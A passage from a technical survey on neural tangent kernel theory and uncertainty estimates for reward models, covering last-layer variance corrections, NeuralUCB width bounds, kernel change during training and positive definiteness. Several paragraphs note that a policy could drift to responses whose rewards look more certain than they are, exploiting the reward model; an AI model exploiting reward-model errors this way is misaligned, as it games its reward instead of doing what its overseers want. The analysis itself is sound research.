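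Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues try to restore the missing variance using only as much computation as a last-layer method. They assume that the gradients for the earlier layers are approximately $A\phi_L(x)$, fit $A$ by ordinary least squares, and substitute this approximation into the full kernel. The embedding then enters the kernel through the matrix $I+A^\top A$ instead of $I$, and they prove that the resulting variance is never below the standard last-layer variance.

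If the embedding has size 1 in some direction, the earlier gradients have size 3, and the noise variance is 1, then the standard variance after $n$ observations is $1/(n+1)$ and the corrected variance is $1/(n+0.1)$. Without data they are 1 and 10, but after ten observations they are 0.091 and 0.099, so the correction matters where data are scarce. It can't restore the variance that comes from $u(x)$, the part of the gradient that the embedding does not predict, because two responses with identical embeddings always get identical scores.

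To save more computation, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate the matrices from a random subset of the training data, and their error bound does not grow with the size of the full set. But for an embedding with 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 95% confidence, their theorem requires a subset of at least a billion examples, even if the features are perfectly evenly spread. Smaller subsets may work, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. In experiments on regression, bandits and unfamiliar inputs, they report better calibration than with standard last-layer methods.

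### Measured differences between the last layer and all layers

Wilson and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that the last layer is generally sufficient. In their theoretical argument, they compare the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels in randomly initialised networks as the widths and the number of training examples grow in proportion. Both kernels can reach the best possible value when the widths are much larger than the number of examples, but only the full kernel can when the number of examples is much larger than the widths.

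This analysis assumes that the labels are independent standard Gaussian noise, unrelated to the inputs. The best possible value is therefore what a model of pure noise would achieve, so the result is weak evidence about functions with structure. After training, the last-layer kernel had the better marginal likelihood in the experiments. But the prior mean in the main comparison is the trained network, whose errors on the training labels are nearly zero. The kernels' marginal likelihoods then differ only through the determinant, which favours the smaller kernel when the prior scale and noise are the same, so a kernel close to zero would score even higher.

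The last-layer version had a better negative log-likelihood on seven of the nine regression data sets, and the full version did better on the other two. Their calibration errors differed by at most 0.004. For larger image classifiers, Wilson and colleagues used the variance of the top predicted probability to distinguish correct predictions from mistakes and from predictions on unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUC for each.

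| Training data | Mistakes, all layers | Mistakes, last layer | Unfamiliar images, all layers | Unfamiliar images, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

The closest case to a reward model is GPT-2 with a classification head for film reviews. The AUC for detecting mistakes was 0.842 when the kernel used all layers and 0.823 when it used only the last. Sampling took 2.55 hours and 71 GB of memory with all layers, compared with 0.26 hours and 21 GB with the last layer. The difference in AUC is within the noise, but with only five runs, the full kernel could plausibly be better by 0.05.

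These findings are compatible with Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' claim that last-layer methods underestimate uncertainty. If last-layer variances were all too small by the same factor, neither the AUC nor the regression calibration results would reveal it, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and Wilson and colleagues fitted the scale before measuring calibration. A developer who used a last-layer variance without fitting the scale would leave that error uncorrected.

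The last-layer version also has an extra, easily overlooked setting, which is when training stops. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and the network's embedding has 2,048 entries. With noise-free labels and linearly independent features, this much data would determine every last-layer weight, and the variance would be zero for every input. In practice, some variance remains because many feature directions are very weak and gradient descent stops before fitting them. In a direction where $F$ has eigenvalue $\mu$, training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the initial variance by $e^{-2\eta\mu t}$. For $\eta t=100$, that leaves 82% of the variance if $\mu=0.001$ and practically none if $\mu=1$. The stopping time therefore acts like a penalty of about $1/(\eta t)$, and it affects the relative scores as well as their overall scale.

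### Coverage on data like the calibration data

Fitting the multiplier can provide its own guarantee, without any assumption about kernels. With 999 held-out examples that have numerical labels, one can divide each absolute error by its score and use the 950th smallest ratio as the multiplier. If a new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any position among them, so the interval contains its label with a probability of at least 95%. This is the basic form of conformal prediction. The guarantee holds even if the scores are unrelated to the errors, but the interval widths then won't show which predictions are less accurate.

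The 95% is an average over inputs from that source. If 5% of the held-out examples are of an unusual kind, the intervals could cover 97% of the ordinary examples and only 57% of the unusual ones, and overall coverage would still be 95%. If a policy then learns to produce mostly the unusual kind, coverage falls towards 57%, which could be predicted from the original held-out data only by examining that group separately. On such responses, the intervals are only as good as the relative scores, and the support for those scores is empirical.

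## The case that practical networks are outside the kernel regime

Fitting the scale can correct intervals that are too narrow by a common factor, but a guarantee also requires the trained network to stay close to kernel regression with a kernel that doesn't depend on the labels. Sceptics object that the theorems require widths too large to build, and that the kernels of ordinary-width networks change during training.

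### The width that NeuralUCB requires

The main theorem of Zhou and colleagues only asks for a width above some polynomial, but the lemmas in the proof give the exponents. One lemma writes the true rewards as a linear function of the initial gradients. It requires

$$m\ge C\,\frac{T^4K^4L^6\ln(T^2K^2L/\delta)}{\lambda_0^4},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $K$ the number of options per round, $L$ the depth of the network and $C$ an unspecified constant. Consider a short run of 1,000 rounds with two options each, a network with three layers of weights, $\lambda_0=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Then $T^4K^4$ is $1.6\times10^{13}$, $L^6$ is 729 and the logarithm is 19.3. Dividing by $\lambda_0^4$ multiplies the result by another 10,000. The necessary width is $2.25\times10^{21}$ times $C$, and two neighbouring hidden layers of that width would have $5\times10^{42}$ weights between them. Even a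 run of ten rounds would need a width of about $10^{13}$ times $C$.

The lemma that establishes the confidence ellipsoid requires an even larger width, at least another constant times $T^7L^{21}(\ln m)^3/\lambda^7$. With $\lambda=1$ and the constant set to 1, the minimum width is about $6\times10^{36}$. A stronger penalty of $\lambda=1{,}000$ would lower it to $4\times10^{14}$, but would also multiply the bias term $\sqrt\lambda\,S$ in the radius by 32 and would not affect the first lemma's requirement.

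The radius $\gamma_t$ contains terms that account for finite width, so we can also ask how large they are for a network that someone could train. One of them is

$$(\lambda+CtL)\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln m}\;L^{7/2}\,t^{5/3}\lambda^{-5/3}\Big(1+\sqrt{t/\lambda}\Big).$$

For a width of 1,024, 100 observations, $L=3$, $\lambda=1$ and $C=1$, the factor in front is 301 and the rest is about 919,000. Their product is $2.8\times10^8$, although the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factor in front is larger than the proof requires, but replacing it with its square root still gives a product of 16 million. The term is already 310 after a single observation. The network would need a width of about $3\times10^{57}$ to bring the term down to 1 after 100 observations.

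With a radius this large, NeuralUCB almost always picks the option with the highest uncertainty score, regardless of the predicted rewards. A difference of four billionths between two options' uncertainty scores outweighs the difference between the best and worst possible rewards. The guarantee is also uninformative, because an interval that extends a million units either way contains every possible reward.

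### Rank and stability of the gradients

Wenger and colleagues measured how far actual networks are from linear. They used two conditions from the theory of natural gradient descent, a training method that takes curvature into account and would fit a linear model with squared loss in a single step. If both conditions hold, the method also converges fast on a neural network. First, the gradients at the training inputs must be linearly independent at initialisation, which makes the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the empirical kernel matrix positive. Second, the gradients must be nearly constant around $\theta_0$. If $J_\theta$ is the matrix whose rows are these gradients, the condition is

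$$\frac{3\,\|J_\theta-J_{\theta_0}\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\le\frac12\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\rho=\frac{3\,\|y-u_0\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

Wenger and colleagues drew random parameter vectors at distance $\rho$ from $\theta_0$ and computed the left-hand side. A single value above 1/2 means the condition fails.

The smallest problem had 16 training points in two dimensions, scaled to length 1, and used the ReLU network from the two-point example, with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. Its smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, so the first condition is easy to meet. But the network failed the stability condition, because its stability measure stayed above 1/2 at every width up to ten million. Fully connected networks with three and five layers showed the same jump near 500 units and also failed the stability condition, and the deeper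 ones were further from linear. The last test used a ten-layer WideResNet, a type of image classifier, on 400 CIFAR-10 images. Its gradients were linearly independent even at small widths, but the stability measure was many orders of magnitude too high, and adding training images made it worse.

The failure at ten million units is consistent with the theorem, which for $N$ training points on this network requires a width of order $N^4/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$. After scaling, all 16 points lie on a quarter circle, so two of them are at most 6 degrees apart, and $\lambda_0$ is at most 0.02. For $\delta=0.05$, the theorem's width requirement is then at least $4\times10^{15}$ times a constant. According to the theory, the change in the gradients shrinks with the width $m$ like $m^{-1/6}$, as slowly as NeuralUCB's finite-width corrections.

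The test is also stricter than ordinary training requires. In the linearised network, the parameters stay within $\rho/3$ of their starting point and move along the training gradients instead of in random directions. A network could therefore fail the stability condition and still make predictions close to those of its linearised version after training. The experiment does show that a full-rank kernel matrix, which is easy to check, is weak evidence that the gradients stay constant.

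Wenger and colleagues plotted the predictions of a three-layer regression network with 128 units per layer alongside those of its infinitely wide limit. The two predicted very different underlying functions, and making the finite network ten times wider did not bring them much closer.

### Bandits and forgetting

To test the theory's use for uncertainty, Wenger and colleagues turned six standard classification data sets into bandit problems. They used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to predict the rewards and linearised Laplace to compute the variances. They compared different ways of setting the scale of the uncertainty.

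| How the scale was set | Result |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' formula for $\gamma_t$ | Second-worst regret overall, often no better than random choice |
| The same formula with 1,024 units per layer | No discernible improvement |
| A constant of 0.01 | Lowest regret |
| Marginal likelihood, fitted once or repeatedly | Close to the lowest regret |

The experimenters found the best constant by trying several on the same problem, which a learner with only one run cannot do. Using the marginal likelihood avoids this search, and every score came from the empirical kernel, so the experiment is one of the better arguments that the kernel formula is useful once its scale has been fitted.

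The experiment is less informative about the guarantee, because Wenger and colleagues did not train the networks with the procedure in the theorem. They used AdamW, a common adaptive optimiser, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. They also approximated the curvature matrix. The results therefore show what happens when someone applies the theoretical radius to an ordinary network. They do not measure coverage, which would be high anyway if the intervals were too wide.

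The third set of experiments concerned forgetting. A network that learns a series of tasks usually gets worse at the earlier ones, and the theory predicts less forgetting in the kernel regime. For a shallow network that learned to recognise digits at nine different rotations, forgetting decreased steadily with width, and the relative change in the weights approached zero. WideResNets behaved this way only when trained briefly. After five epochs (passes through the data) per task, the wider networks forgot less, mainly because they had learned less. After 50 epochs, width no longer reduced forgetting, and the weights still changed considerably at widths beyond those in common use.

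Wenger and colleagues object to explaining or justifying NTK-based methods by the kernel regime when the networks in question are not in it. They don't claim that these methods perform badly in general. They tested architectures in current use, and don't claim that theory cannot describe wider networks or networks with a different scaling. They did not study other infinite-width theories.

### What moves the kernel

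During training, the kernel changes at a rate equal to a third-order kernel multiplied by the remaining training errors. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) derives this equation and shows that the third-order kernel changes at a rate set by a fourth-order one, and so on. Infinite-width theory sets the third-order kernel to zero, so the kernel stays constant during training.

A very small network makes the size of the change visible. Let the input be fixed at 1 and the output be

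$$f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_rw_r,$$

with all $a_r$ and $w_r$ trainable and initially standard Gaussian. The kernel is a single number, $K=\frac1m\sum_r(a_r^2+w_r^2)$, which starts near 2. For very small steps towards a label $y$, the equations are

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\eta K(f-y),\qquad \frac{dK}{dt}=-\frac{4\eta}{m}\,f\,(f-y).$$

They keep $K^2-4f^2/m$ constant. If the output starts at zero and reaches $y$, the kernel goes from 2 to $\sqrt{4+4y^2/m}$, so its change depends on the size of the labels as well as the width. With $y=1$, the kernel ends at 2.010 for 100 units and 2.0001 for 10,000, so the kernel regime is an excellent approximation. With $y=10$ and 100 units, it ends at 2.83, which is 41% above its initial value.

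Depth strengthens the effect. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that, for randomly initialised ReLU networks, the kernel's standard deviation and its average change in the first training step both grow exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. So when depth and width are both large, the kernel is random at initialisation and changes as soon as training begins. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) finds that the leading corrections to a network's predictions are of the order of depth divided by width.

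This ratio can be small in practice. It is 0.016 for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and an embedding with 768 entries. A ratio this small is not enough to show that language models are in the kernel regime, because it gives only an order of magnitude, and the factor that multiplies it depends on the data, the labels and the training procedure. These results are also for fully connected networks, whereas language models are transformers.

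Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, use diagrams from particle physics to calculate how the kernel's statistics at finite width differ from their infinite-width values. Their first-order corrections agree with the statistics of sampled networks at widths of about 20 or more. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, these corrections are zero when the kernel pairs an input with itself. Kernel values for pairs of different inputs do need correcting, and those values determine how much one training example reduces the uncertainty about another. The corrections can be used to predict the statistics of narrow networks, but the interval theorems assume a fixed kernel, which these networks still do not have.

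### Large learning rates

The equations above assume very small steps. For a single step of ordinary size, with a label of 0, the same network gives

$$f_{\rm new}=f\Big(1-\eta K+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{m}\Big),\qquad K_{\rm new}=K-\frac{\eta f^2}{m}\,(4-\eta K).$$

With a constant kernel and no correction term, the output would converge to the label only if $\eta K$ were below 2. Lee and colleagues' upper limit on the learning rate generalizes this condition to many inputs.

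With 10,000 units, an initial output of 1 and a learning rate of 1.25, $\eta K$ is 2.5. At each step the output changes sign, and at first it also grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten steps its size is about 33. By then $f^2/m$ is no longer negligible, so the kernel falls quickly and training converges. The kernel ends at 1.03, about half its initial value.

A network with a million units needs six more steps to reach its largest output, about 325, and its kernel also ends at 1.03. In this example, more width delays the kernel's change but does not reduce it. Practitioners often choose the learning rate by raising it until training almost fails, so they may leave the kernel regime at any finite width.

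In larger networks, the biggest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix often rises during training until it hovers near the stability limit, a state called the edge of stability. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) analyses how the kernel changes there. The 2019 paper on finite depth and width notes that wide networks with a large initial learning rate often outperform the predictions of the infinite-width kernel.

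### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

The mean-field scaling that Huang and Deng review scales the small network's output by $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$ and multiplies the learning rate by $m$. This removes the factor $1/m$ from the equation for $K$, and training now keeps $K^2-4f^2$ constant. For $y=1$ the kernel rises from 2 to 2.83, an increase of 41% at any width.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classify such scalings by the exponents that set how the learning rate, the initial weights and the weight multipliers depend on width. Some choices make training blow up as the width grows, and others leave the network stuck at its initial function. They prove that every other choice leads to either a kernel limit or feature learning, but not both. The NTK scaling and the standard scaling both lead to kernel limits.

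Yang and Hu's own proposal, the maximal update parametrisation or μP, leads to feature learning. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that it is maximal because every layer learns features, and a larger multiplier on any layer would make the changes during training grow without bound as the width increases. Yang and Hu calculated the infinite-width limit of μP for Word2Vec, a method for learning vectors that represent words, and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, this limit outperformed the kernel limits and finite networks.

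*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models. For these optimisers, the alternative to feature learning is somewhat more general than the kernel regime, because they transform the gradients nonlinearly. Pretraining still does not change the features, as in the kernel limit, so a network pretrained on a large amount of text has no advantage on a new task over a freshly initialised one.

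Developers start from a pretrained language model because its features help, so pretraining must have changed those features. This is a strong argument against describing a reward model's whole training history with one fixed kernel. It leaves open whether the later training on comparisons is nearly linear, since that training starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews other theoretical results on the limits of fixed kernels, for inputs distributed evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. With about $d^{1.5}$ examples in $d$ dimensions (about 32,000 examples for 1,000 dimensions), kernel regression learns only the linear part of the true function, and the error from all the higher-degree parts remains. If the function depends on only a few directions in the input, a network that learns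 those directions could learn more from the same data.

According to a result described in the same review, a fully connected network in the kernel limit with ordinary Gaussian starting weights learns slowly however smooth the true function is. Its average squared error falls only like $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the input dimension. In 20 dimensions, halving the error would take about 200 times as much data. This happens because training removes the network's random initial output only near the data. Li and colleagues consider this a sign that the kernel theory diverges from real networks. The interval theorems avoid the problem by assuming mirrored starting weights, which is another way their networks differ from those most people train.

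### Measurements of kernel change

Early measurements showed that the kernel changes during training in ordinary networks. Li and colleagues list experiments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, on how well the kernel matches the labels, meaning how much of the label pattern lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Several found that the match improves as training progresses, which speeds up learning.

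*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) makes a more systematic comparison. It computes the kernel matrix of convolutional image classifiers on 256 training images before and after training, and measures the rotation

$$R=1-\frac{\langle\mathbf K_{\rm after},\mathbf K_{\rm before}\rangle}{\|\mathbf K_{\rm after}\|\,\|\mathbf K_{\rm before}\|},$$

where the inner product multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The rotation is zero if all entries grow by the same factor. In the earlier example with two inputs 60 degrees apart, it would be 0.05 if training reduced the kernel value between them from 1/6 to zero and left the diagonal alone.

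Rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to width. It was substantial even when the initial weights were so small that the kernel hardly varied from one random start to another. A kernel that starts close to its limit therefore does not necessarily stay there. The paper notes that deep networks with such small initial weights train poorly and may need more steps to reach the target error, which may complicate this result. The ratio alone did not determine the rotation, and networks with the same ratio behaved most alike when the initial weights were large.

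A developer who fits the scale of the uncertainty scores to data can ignore uniform growth of the kernel, because the fitted multiplier absorbs it. Rotation of the kernel still matters, because it changes which responses are similar under the kernel and therefore changes their relative uncertainty scores.

*Depth-induced NTK* (2025) finds that, in networks with shortcut connections between layers, a kernel designed for great depth moves less during training as the networks get deeper. This finding is compatible with the claim that kernels move more when depth is large relative to width, although it seems to contradict the results above. The experiment set the width to the square of the depth parameter, so doubling the depth quadrupled the width and halved the ratio of depth to width. The data were points on a circle with a smooth label function, and training lasted 20 epochs.

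### A direct comparison with kernel regression

Kernel change is only indirect evidence about predictions. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether wide networks make the same predictions as NTK regression. They drew 50 random functions from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. For each function, they computed noiseless values at 1,000 inputs with 15 dimensions and used two thirds of them for training. The networks had 10,000 units per hidden layer.

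| Predictor | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Regression with the NTK that generated the data | 0.063 |
| Regression with the covariance of untrained networks | 0.063 |
| Regression with a kernel unrelated to networks | 0.104 |
| Trained network, two hidden layers | 0.192 |
| Trained network, one hidden layer | 0.207 |

If the equivalence held, the one-hidden-layer network should have roughly matched the result in the first row. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence doesn't hold well in practice.

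Some of the gap would exist even in a perfect kernel regime, because a single network keeps a random term from its initial weights. The ordering that He and colleagues proved limits the variance of this term to at most the NTK posterior variance, which here averages $0.063^2$, or 0.004. If the initialisation matched the kernel, this term could raise the network's error to 0.089, but it cannot explain an error of 0.207.

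Incomplete training might explain the result. Liu and colleagues report no training losses, and the slowest part of the error shrinks at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the posterior variance at any training input given all the others, so it should be no more than about 0.004. With the NTK scaling and their learning rate of 0.002, 3,000 epochs of plain single-example updates would remove only about 5% of the error in that eigenvalue's direction. Larger batches would remove even less. The networks with two hidden layers trained for twice as many epochs, which could also explain why they did slightly better. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the equivalence fails or the networks hadn't trained long enough for it to apply.

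Regression with the covariance of untrained networks, shown in the second row of the table, uses the training labels. It gives the average prediction of wide networks in which only the last layer trains, so there is no reason to expect a large error. Liu and colleagues nevertheless see another contradiction in this row, on the grounds that untrained networks have learned nothing from the data.

The comparison would be more informative if it included a linearised copy of each network, trained for the same number of steps. The gap between each network and its copy would then measure the departure from the kernel regime separately from the effect of slow convergence.

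### Weaker conditions and trained kernels

Defenders of the theory can answer that its width conditions are sufficient, but that nobody has shown them to be necessary. A result by Bowman and Montúfar, which Wenger and colleagues cite, needs a width only about as large as the number of training examples, if training stops at a suitable time. Lee and colleagues' experiments also found close agreement at widths far below those the NeuralUCB lemmas require. The requirement of $10^{21}$ units therefore reflects the method of proof more than the width at which networks start to behave like kernels.

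A given network may still be close to its linear copy, but this answer doesn't guarantee it. To use the interval for an actual network, someone has to prove a much better width condition or measure the difference in predictions between the two. A measurement covers only the inputs tested, and a policy in reinforcement learning will later produce different ones.

The more promising defence is to give up the fixed kernel and compute the variance from the trained network's gradients, as linearised Laplace does. The marginal-likelihood scale performed well in Wenger and colleagues' bandit experiments, which supports this approach.

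Learned features can also make the uncertainty estimates worse in the situation that matters most for reward models, when a policy produces responses that differ from the training data. Suppose responses differ in two properties, and the initial kernel gives both the same weight. Only the first property varies in the training comparisons, so training triples the size of its features. The kernel then gives the first property nine times the weight of the second. If the true reward depends equally on both, a scale that is right for the first property makes the standard deviation for the second three times too small. Held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal the error, because the second property doesn't vary in them either. A policy that starts to change the second property would find responses whose rewards look more certain than they are.

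If instead the second property varied in the training data but did not affect people's choices, its lower weight would be correct. The initial kernel would then overstate the uncertainty, and the trained kernel would give a better estimate. Which case applies depends on the data the features were learned from, and can't be determined from the amount of rotation.

Trained features also violate an assumption in the proof of the interval for kernel ridge regression, which is that the features do not depend on the noise in the labels. A network learns its features from those labels, so training may have strengthened a direction partly because the noise happened to line up with it. The variance formula would then give a low variance for an effect that is partly coincidence.

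Splitting the data removes this problem. A developer can train the network on one half, freeze its gradients, and use the other half to fit a linear correction to its predictions. Given the first half, the features don't depend on the noise in the second half, so the ridge interval applies however far the kernel moved and however narrow the network is. However, only half the data reduce the variance, and the developer has to assume that the network's remaining error is a linear function of the frozen gradients, with a norm below a known bound.

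## What positive definiteness assumes and what it costs

Besides a kernel that stays fixed, the theorems about wide networks assume that the kernel matrix is positive definite. For any coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_n$,

$$c^\top\mathbf K\,c=\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big\|^2,$$

so no eigenvalue is ever negative, and one is zero only if some combination of the gradient features cancels. The assumption therefore means that the gradients at the inputs are linearly independent, a condition that Wenger and colleagues' networks met at quite modest widths.

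A kernel is strictly positive definite if its matrix is positive definite for every finite set of distinct inputs. Strict positive definiteness is a property of the network's architecture, while the matrix's smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ depends on the data. As two inputs approach each other, their gradients become nearly equal and $\lambda_0$ goes to zero, even for a strictly positive definite kernel. Most positivity theorems show only that $\lambda_0$ is above zero, but the guarantees for trained networks depend on how far above zero it is.

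### Which networks and inputs qualify

For the ReLU network with one hidden layer and a trained first layer, Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ if no two inputs are parallel. The reason is geometric. For this kernel, $c^\top\mathbf K c$ is the average, over random weight vectors $w$, of the squared length of

$$\sum_i c_i\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_i\ge0\}.$$

If the average is zero, the sum is zero for almost every $w$. When $w$ crosses the plane $w\cdot x_j=0$, only the term for $x_j$ switches on or off, because no other input is parallel to $x_j$. The sum changes by $c_jx_j$, but it is zero on both sides of the plane, so $c_j=0$. The same argument works for every input.

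Inputs that point in opposite directions also count as parallel. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) shows that sets containing both $x$ and $-x$ can make an NTK matrix singular. For the first-layer kernel, six points evenly spaced around a circle are enough to do this. The kernel's values for points 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees apart are 1/2, 1/6, −1/12 and 0. If we multiply the columns of the kernel matrix by alternating signs, every row adds up to $1/2-2/6-2/12=0$. A linearised network that starts from zero therefore can't fit the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and ends at 1/2 on all six points.

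Biases remove this obstacle, because adding a trainable constant to each first-layer unit is equivalent to appending a 1 to every input, and after that no two distinct inputs are parallel. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves strict positive definiteness for fully connected and residual ReLU networks with biases.

Similar results cover many other networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the condition on parallel inputs to deep fully connected networks. Jacot and colleagues' result covers inputs on the unit sphere and any non-polynomial activation with bounded slope. *The Positivity of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Carvalho, Costa and colleagues, 2024) covers any depth and any non-polynomial activation. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) summarises the mildest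 known conditions as distinct inputs and an activation that is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial. Distinct inputs are not enough for a network without biases, because the six points are also distinct.

Polynomial activations do not give a positive definite kernel because they generate too few functions. With the activation $z^2$ and two-dimensional inputs, the first-layer kernel produces only quadratic forms, which have three coefficients, so the kernel matrix for any four inputs is singular.

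A finite network has a similar limit, since the rank of its empirical kernel matrix can't exceed its number of parameters. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) shows that a network learning addition modulo $p$ must have a singular kernel matrix for $n$ examples if it has fewer than $n/(3p)$ hidden units. Language models have enough parameters to avoid a singular matrix, but their last layers often don't. If the last-layer embedding has 4,096 entries, the last-layer kernel matrix for 50,000 texts has at least 45,904 zero eigenvalues.

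Less is known about attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) assumes positivity for attention layers and shows that this assumption is equivalent to a condition on the functions that small parameter changes can produce. It notes that the smallest eigenvalue can at least be computed numerically.

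### Known bounds on the smallest eigenvalue

Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, bound $\lambda_0$ by how close the inputs are to one another. They consider wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, both layers trained, and inputs of length 1 in $d\ge3$ dimensions. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance from any input to another input or to another input's negative. With high probability $\lambda_0$ is at least a constant times

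$$\delta^2\Big(1+\frac{d\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln d}\Big)^{-3},$$

and at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs. The number of inputs matters only through these distances. For $\delta=0.01$ and 1,000 dimensions, the lower bound is about $3\times10^{-13}$ and the upper bound can be as high as 0.01, apart from the constants, so the theorem leaves the actual value very uncertain.

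The bounds are closer together for inputs drawn uniformly at random from the sphere, where $\lambda_0$ lies between $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 100,000 inputs, these powers are 0.01 and 0.1 in 11 dimensions, and both are above 0.95 in 1,001 dimensions. Earlier results such as *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) cover deep ReLU networks, but only for random data whose dimension grows with the number of examples. High dimension alone does not make $\lambda_0$ large for a reward model, because responses to the same prompt are not independent random directions and some may be almost identical.

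### What the proofs need it for

When $\lambda_0$ is positive, training can remove all the error, which was impossible with the six points. Du and colleagues show that if the width is of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $\delta$ is now the allowed probability of failure, then with high probability the squared error falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$.

The fourth power comes from combining two bounds on how far the weights move during training. To keep the smallest eigenvalue above $\lambda_0/2$, the proof requires each weight vector to move by at most a constant times $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$. But a small $\lambda_0$ also slows convergence, which lets the weights move by up to order $\sqrt n\,\|y-u_0\|/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$. Keeping this distance within the limit requires $\sqrt m$ to grow like $1/\lambda_0^2$, so $m$ must grow like $1/\lambda_0^4$.

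The proof for NeuralUCB also needs a positive $\lambda_0$ to write the true rewards in terms of gradients. Zhou and colleagues call the assumption mild and say it holds if no two contexts are parallel. That is a reasonable argument for $\lambda_0>0$, but it doesn't show that $\lambda_0$ is large enough to keep the required width manageable.

### Two inputs 0.01 radians apart

Two nearly identical inputs make $\lambda_0$, the smallest eigenvalue of the first-layer kernel matrix, close to zero. If the angle between them is 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees), their kernel value is 0.4984, compared with 0.5 for an input with itself. The $2\times2$ kernel matrix for this pair has eigenvalues 0.998 and 0.0016. Adding more inputs cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue, so $\lambda_0$ is at most 0.0016 for any data set that contains such a pair.

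This cap also applies at finite width. According to *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021), if two inputs are at angle $\theta$, the smallest eigenvalue in a finite random network is at most $3\theta^2/8+3\theta/(4\pi)$ with high probability. At 0.01 radians, this limit is 0.0024. The paper also notes that a large enough set of inputs on a sphere must contain a close pair.

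Suppose the true rewards of the two inputs are 1 and 0. The table compares the requirements with those for inputs 60 degrees apart.

| | 60 degrees apart | 0.01 radians apart |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ | 0.33 | 0.0016 |
| Norm of the simplest function with values 1 and 0 | 1.5 | 17.6 |
| $1/\lambda_0^4$ | 81 | $1.5\times10^{11}$ |

The large norm comes from the rewards as well as the inputs. If both rewards were 1, a norm of 1.42 would be enough. But a developer who wants intervals that allow for rewards of 1 and 0 has to set the norm bound to at least 17.6. That bound applies at every input, so at an input unlike any in the training set, the interval's half-width is 12.4, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1.

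With a smaller norm bound, the intervals can miss the true value even though the kernel matrix is positive definite. Suppose only the first input has a label, a noise-free 1. Kernel regression predicts 0.997 for its near-duplicate, whose true value is 0, and with a norm bound of 2 the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.11. The label gives no reason to think the bound is too low, because a function of norm 1.41 fits it. Two answers to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit could be such a pair if the network's gradients are nearly the same for both.

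Some layers can also bring inputs closer together. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer that turns the matrix of inputs $X$ into $XX^\top X$. This cubes the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products. The layer would reduce the angle between the pair above from 0.01 to $2.5\times10^{-7}$ radians. The calculation does not directly estimate how similar two responses become in a language model, because attention there mixes tokens within one text, while the simplified layer mixes the inputs that the kernel matrix compares.

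### A positive definite kernel that still changes

Positive definiteness helps to prove that the kernel of a wide network stays nearly constant under the squared loss, but Yu and colleagues use it to prove that the kernel does not stay nearly constant under the logistic loss. If the empirical kernel stayed close to a positive definite NTK throughout training, every training error would go to zero. Under the logistic loss, an error goes to zero only if the output grows without bound, which requires unbounded parameters. The kernel on the training inputs would then also grow without bound, so it could not have stayed close to the NTK.

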